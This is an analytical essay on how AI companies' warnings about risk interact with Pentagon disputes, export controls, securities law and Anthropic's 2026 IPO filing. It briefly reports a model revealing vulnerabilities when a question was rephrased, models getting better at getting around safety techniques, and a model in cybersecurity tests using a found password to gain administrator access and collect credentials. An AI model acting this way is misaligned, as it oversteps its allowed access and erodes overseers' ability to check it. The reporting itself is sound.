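Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had used the talks for public relations. Anthropic did present itself as principled, and Amodei told his staff that the safety terms in a Pentagon deal its competitor OpenAI had announced were "safety theater". But publicity is a poor explanation for the final refusal. By 26 February Anthropic knew what Hegseth had threatened, and it later estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.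 Anthropic gave that estimate while trying to prove harm in court, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. The refusal was a costly signal that Anthropic meant what it said about the two uses.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the official case in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that it had demanded an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction.

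An Anthropic executive had added to his distrust by questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a little-known website's summary of the later appeals ruling. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

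Commanders have good reason not to want a supplier they would have to call during a battle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", and that officials accountable to voters should decide how to fight. These are reasons to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but they are not evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

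The evidence for sabotage weakened once the Pentagon had to defend it in court. Anthropic showed that it could not reach or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Changing a model's behaviour meant training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government dropped most of its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

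Officials' behaviour also suggests that they did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." People don't normally negotiate a new contract with a company they believe is about to sabotage them. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Hegseth could still consistently have thought Claude both valuable and risky, because depending on a product makes its supplier's conditions more dangerous.

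### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In March Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace". In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

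On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She cancelled Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation before her. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The rulings are partly compatible because they apply different laws. The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The appeals majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude by training it, and the majority reasoned that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting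 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

The judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument that he acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of its opinions. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Officials also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and they acted only when he refused the term.

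This is good evidence that the Pentagon would tolerate general talk about safety, but weaker evidence about how it would treat criticism of itself. Amodei refused the term and criticized it in the same public statement, so the timing can't show which led to the punishment. No known company refused quietly, which would have allowed a useful comparison. Lin relied instead on what officials wrote. Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had grown, and Hegseth's announcement attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The majority thought such language was a poor guide to whether an official decision is lawful, but it is fairly good evidence of what annoyed the officials who made the decision.

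A supplier therefore risks little by publishing essays about dangerous AI, but a lot by publicly refusing a particular military use. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures would chill professional debate, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. They did so in a personal capacity, so their employers did not have to take a side against a customer.

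On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but other agencies can buy it.

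### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The models returned on 1 July.

The reported grounds were a security test by Amazon. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes media reports that Amazon's researchers found they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. According to some reports, they had told Anthropic first. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hurt it.

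Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give the same information without any trick. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the ability normal in any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so withdrawing them hurts defenders too. He thought the usual remedy was to tell the developer about the problem and let them fix it.

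Some people concluded that developers were now better off keeping quiet about danger. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that this kind of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research and might make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. Anthropic had announced in April that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and two months later the government restricted that model's successors.

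Such a penalty makes the remaining warnings more believable, but it also deters developers from warning about some dangerous models. In the earlier example of 1,000 new models, publicity-seeking developers warned about 180 of the 200 dangerous ones, but only 27% of all their warnings were correct. Now suppose that a warning may bring a shutdown, so they warn about only 120 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones. The share of correct warnings rises to 60%, because developers are less likely to risk a shutdown for publicity. But they now fail to warn about 80 dangerous models instead of 20.

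The June case is an imperfect example because the reported trigger was a competitor's test, not anything Anthropic had said. A developer that had kept quiet could have received the same order. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model's cyber abilities as "Critical" later that year, so the episode did not stop the largest companies from giving warnings. Its effect on smaller companies, or on the disclosure of findings that outsiders would not discover, is harder to know.

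### What armed forces say about human control

Armed forces usually describe AI as an assistant to the people who decide. When the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its 2026 conflict with Iran, it said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. Such statements reassure voters, allies, and suppliers whose employees might object, as Google's did over Project Maven. However, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not require a person to approve each attack.

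A military can also keep a person in the process without giving them time to judge. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target was lawful.

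The officers were anonymous and the magazine is critical of the war, but testimony from six people with direct knowledge is substantial evidence. Their account could be true even if nobody lied in saying that a person makes the final decision. Suppose the system marks 100 men and is wrong about ten. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each, checking only that the target is male, will approve all 100 in about 33 minutes, including the ten mistakes. At half an hour each, the work would take 50 hours. Armies buy such systems largely for speed, so they have an incentive to shorten the human check while still mentioning it in their statements. A more informative statement would give the time spent on each target and how often reviewers reject one.

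Suppliers have a similar incentive to describe their products as powerful and safely under control. Anthropic's statement that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons is more credible than most because it worked against the company's sales.

### The argument from China

Officials and companies often justify military AI, and much else, by pointing to China. The argument resembles Cold War appeals to Soviet progress, but people now use it to support opposite policies. Amodei argued in January 2025 that the United States should restrict sales of advanced chips to China to keep its lead. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has argued that selling them keeps America ahead because it makes the world's programmers depend on American technology. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", then said hours later that China was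 "nanoseconds behind".

Each man's view suits his company, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to supply them. OpenAI also cited Chinese competition in March 2025, when it asked the White House for freedom to train on copyrighted work. It said the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such material and American ones could not.

China's progress is easier to check than the Soviet Union's was. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so outsiders can test them against American ones, and the models are strong. Linthicum warned that foreign customers might turn to Chinese models if Washington kept withdrawing American products. But China's small lag doesn't show whether selling it chips, banning those sales or relaxing copyright would help. Public models also reveal little about what China's armed forces can do,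 and claims about military capability are the ones that most often support military spending.

### Secrecy about model testing

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But the export controls followed that month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

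In early November 2026, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Officials may have good reasons to withhold some of it, since a detailed report of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and developers share trade secrets with testers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether officials restrict a model because of its test results or because they dislike its developer. Outsiders can reasonably wonder, because the same government has called one developer's staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

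An AI developer that doesn't know which results lead to a restriction can't tell whether publishing a worrying finding will bring help or a ban. "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this," Wysopal said of the June decision. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results from its tests of American models and discloses the mistakes in its own setup, without giving attackers instructions.

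## What AI companies say when they sell shares, 2026

In early June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1, an early step towards an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $75 billion in its own IPO that month. The companies were now addressing investors as well as customers, voters and officials, and securities law began to affect what they could say.

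### What securities law rewards

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it has publicly filed an S-1. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, and an interview that stirs up interest in the shares can count as one. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's IPO. Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what the founders had said.

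A company may still publish a short notice under the SEC's Rule 135. In its notice of 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said little more than that it had submitted a draft, had not set a price or number of shares, and was not making an offer. A company can also keep making ordinary business announcements and sound out large investors privately. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, a series of presentations to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, so it could begin its roadshow as early as 10 November.

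These limits make boasting risky, but they do less to discourage warnings. A lawyer who would stop a chief executive from forecasting huge profits might not see a forecast of catastrophe as an attempt to sell shares, though some of the industry's critics do.

Once the S-1 is public, the main legal danger is leaving something out. Anthropic eventually sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Suppose its lawyers had thought of an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of halving the share price. If the company left it out, the event happened, and a court thought the omission important, buyers could claim up to about $40.7 billion. The expected cost of the omission is therefore up to about $41 million, while a paragraph about the risk might cost a few thousand dollars in legal fees. Adding the paragraph saves the company money unless it lowers the sale price by more than about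 0.05%, and buyers who have read 90 pages of risks will hardly react to one more.

Specific warnings also help protect a company from lawsuits over failed forecasts, because courts often dismiss these complaints if the company published the warnings beside the forecast. In 1995 Congress strengthened this protection for companies already on the stock market but excluded IPOs, so a company going public depends more on the wording of its own warnings.

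But not every warning protects a company. The SEC asks for risks specific to the business, and a company may mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing privacy failures as a possibility after it had discovered one. Readers therefore learn more from an S-1 when the company describes past incidents than when it lists things that might go wrong.

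### Softer forecasts about jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He sounded more hopeful on 5 May 2026, at a financial services briefing with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

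Whether this saves jobs depends on demand. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and AI does nine hours of that work. A team of ten can then write ten times as many reports. If customers want ten times as many, all ten people keep their jobs, but if demand only triples, the employer needs only three of them. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption", so he had changed his emphasis more than his forecast.

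Sam Altman of OpenAI went further on 26 May, saying he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. According to Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (2026), he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Six days later, Anthropic announced its draft S-1. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) advised readers to consider when executives make predictions as well as what they predict.

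The evidence gave them some reason to soften. Yale's Budget Lab had still found no significant change in the jobs most exposed to AI. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic benefits from that finding, but Yale's researchers don't sell AI. However, Amodei's forecast had up to four years left to run, and one year without a clear effect on jobs is only modest evidence against it.

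The companies also had reasons unrelated to an IPO to soften their public statements. In April a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. A week later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible", according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026). The article also cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

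The IPO plans, the labour data and the public backlash were all reasons to make milder forecasts about jobs, so the timing can't show which of them mattered most. Altman's statements after September 2026, when OpenAI gave up its plan to list that year, offer a partial test. If he returned to darker forecasts without new data to support them, that would suggest the IPO plan had led him to soften them.

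### Sharper talk about a slowdown

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain, and OpenAI predicted it by March 2028, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report. Anthropic proposed a global system for pausing work on the most capable models, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary.

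Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said this talk came across as "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at the public backlash. Other critics predicted nearly the opposite. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) forecast that the companies would stop using frightening language before listing and replace "existential" with "enterprise-grade". It relied on a report by the computer scientist Cal Newport that some investors, whom he did not name, had privately asked founders to stop scaring customers.

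If both more warnings and fewer warnings count as proof of a financial motive, no evidence can disprove that motive. But each explanation can be tested separately. If the slowdown talk was only marketing for the IPO, the companies should lose interest in it after selling their shares and avoid any commitment that costs them much. If going public discourages warnings, executives should have given fewer and vaguer ones as the sale approached.

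The June proposals are weak evidence of sincerity because they cost little. Suppose a pause would cost a company $20 billion, and the company thinks there is a 1% chance that every competitor, including the Chinese ones, will agree to it. The offer's expected cost is then $200 million, which the company might recover in goodwill. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be $10 billion, and a company that didn't want a pause would be reckless to propose one. Still, OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority able to limit the growth of AI's abilities, so it did not invent the idea for its IPO.

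### Amodei's defence and the September warnings

On 15 August, between Anthropic's confidential draft and its public filing, Amodei defended his warnings in a post on X. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" rather than warnings by him or other executives. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei also says that some people had advised Anthropic to run a cheerful marketing campaign. He thought it wouldn't work, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on such promises.

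Amodei's claim about causes is only partly convincing. In the Zurich experiments of 2024, people who read a few headlines about extinction became more worried about it, so warnings do have some effect on opinion. But he said only that warnings were not the primary cause, and the experiments can't show whether that is true. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also argued that honesty about risks was no worse for public trust than avoiding the subject, and might be better. If he is right, his warnings do Anthropic little harm and so are weaker evidence of his sincerity, though he was rejecting advice to be more upbeat before an IPO.

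In September the warnings became blunter. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI's developers believe it could kill everyone, and put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Three days after Coxon's post began to spread, Amodei published his essay calling for AI companies to pace themselves. Ortutay reports that Amodei also warned that month that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet might exist in six to 12 months. Because that forecast has a deadline, people will be able to check at least whether such a system exists.

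Some readers saw all this as an attempt to raise the value of AI companies' shares. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke answers that AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, long before there were shares to promote. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had given the public too little information to support such a grave claim.

The September statements are strong evidence against the prediction that listing would silence the companies. Hubinger used far stronger language than a cautious securities lawyer would choose, about seven weeks before Anthropic published its S-1. OpenAI went beyond statements and scrapped a model, GPT-6.1, over safety concerns, according to the blogger Reece (2026). Reece welcomed that decision but responded "Yawn" to news of Anthropic's planned risk factors, because he was tired of the "extreme rhetoric".

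### Anthropic's S-1

The length of a company's risk factors is a poor measure of the danger its technology poses, and their contents are more useful. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the 2012 IPO filing of Meta, then called Facebook, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, an article for Axios. They make up nearly 30% of Anthropic's filing. Quantinuum's run to 50,400 words, although nobody expects the quantum computers it makes to threaten human survival.

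According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization" share the concern about existential risk. It warned that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened.

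Anthropic also described past events, including the four break-ins its models carried out during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills writes, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It had disclosed the incidents before, but it was now describing them to people who could sue if the account was misleading.

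Some of the risks Anthropic described to investors come from its own warnings about AI. Its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). For example, officials might investigate the company or treat it worse in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic had already had a dispute with the Pentagon, so the risk was not just hypothetical. The company still said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

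### Whether the filing is candid

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety.

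Mills and Mowshowitz use different standards. Mills compares the S-1 with other companies' filings, and no earlier one went so far. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Hubinger had written that AI could kill all humans and gave a probability, while the S-1 has the vaguer statement that AI "could pose" catastrophic or existential risks. By the definition of downplaying used here, Mowshowitz has a good case if the company's leaders believe anything like Hubinger's figure or Amodei's 10% to 25%. A reader of the S-1 would learn that they take extinction seriously, but not that some of them think the chance of it is about one in six.

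Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In June, Anthropic had warned the public that AI improving AI could lead to a loss of control. Both statements may be true, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. But it was asking investors to fund the development it wanted governments to be able to pause. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's only commitment on the pace of development was to admit outside evaluators, and that it left the rest to an industry-wide agreement.

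Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company counted harms only where they might cost its shareholders money. The filing covers job losses and mentions overreliance on AI once in passing, but it omits the erosion of workers' skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about risks to everyone else. He has an interest in the proposal, because he runs a register of AI harms that such a statement could draw on, but he is right that an S-1 is meant to protect people who buy the shares. A company can comply fully with securities law without estimating how its products harm anyone else.

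Ordinary shareholders will have little formal power to change Anthropic's message. Under the structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. But shareholders who dislike Anthropic's warnings can sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to pay staff in shares and raise more money.

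### What investors made of the warnings

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company priced them at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale was the largest IPO on record and that the shares rose on their first day of trading. In the roadshow video, Amodei had spoken of both "an age of miracles" and managing AI's risks.

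This success doesn't show that the warnings helped sell the shares, or that investors disbelieved the warnings. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. A share otherwise worth $100 is then worth $90 to her on average, but so is $100 in cash, because she can't spend either if she is dead. The risk therefore gives her no reason to prefer cash. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he worried far less about extinction than about security or operational failures, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty update.

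According to Anthropic's S-1, the company had committed to about $750 billion of computing, some of it with minimum payments, while its customers could cut their spending quickly. A fall in demand may matter more to investors like Malek than the end of the world, which would wipe out their other investments too.

### What other large companies acknowledge

Most large companies say much less than Anthropic about AI's dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied 200 listed companies: the world's 100 largest by market value in December 2025, and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model classified the documents first, and people reviewed every result. The study counted a company as recognizing a risk if it publicly acknowledged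 that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it did not say what it was doing about it.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight points either way. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluing of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned competitive pressure to neglect safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated it among the most severe risks.

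The pattern is clearest among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% of whom acknowledged discrimination as a risk in the sample, while only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Legal incentives could explain much of this. Discrimination is already illegal in many settings, so a company can expect lawsuits and questions from regulators about it, while few laws mention misalignment. Suing over an annual report is also harder than suing over an S-1, because American investors must usually prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

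But companies that don't mention misalignment aren't necessarily downplaying it. Some may not think it is a serious risk, and others may be working on it without saying so. General-purpose developers are a small part of the sample, so one or two companies could change the percentages noticeably. The 15% also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that warn most about misalignment, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers chose their sample. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the researchers' other funders are in the sample. Saeri and colleagues say that none of them influenced the results.

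### Warnings as evidence in court

Chakravorti notes that Anthropic had told investors its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". On 12 November, less than three weeks after the S-1 appeared and six days before Anthropic priced its shares, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

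American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it. A warning can help show that a company knew of a possible danger, making it harder for the company to claim ignorance later. The warning does not prove that the danger is real, because a chief executive's predictions about extinction or jobs can be wrong. The plaintiffs may also struggle because California's main unfair competition law requires private parties to show that they have already lost money or property, and the catastrophe they fear has not happened.

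Even an unsuccessful lawsuit gives companies a reason to warn less. A company's lawyers may now ask executives to avoid stating probabilities and to use the vaguer language of the S-1. But avoiding warnings did not protect Meta, which is also a defendant even though Mark Zuckerberg has largely dismissed the danger.

### A limit on capability

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief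 scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a sentence. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that no laboratory could go below without showing its safeguards.

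Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If two models had the same perplexity of 4, one could then become a far better programmer through months of practice without predicting text any better, and a limit on perplexity alone would not restrain it.

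Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI and might prefer a different measure for commercial reasons. But he is best known for a 2020 paper showing that language models get steadily better at prediction as size, data and computing power increase, so he has no obvious reason to belittle that measure. His objection also doesn't depend on his authority, because readers can see for themselves that a model may improve in ways a prediction score doesn't capture. OpenAI's motives are also hard to infer from the proposal alone. A limit set just beyond its current models would hold back a competitor about to overtake it, while a limit set near them would restrain OpenAI first.

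The timing is slightly more informative, because neither company's behavior fits the idea that the slowdown talk was only pre-IPO marketing. Anthropic was still publishing data and discussing how to slow down two weeks after its IPO was due to close on 20 November, and OpenAI made its proposal after dropping its plan to list that year. However, Anthropic still has a share price to support, OpenAI may list later, and neither company has yet accepted a limit that would force it to delay a profitable model.
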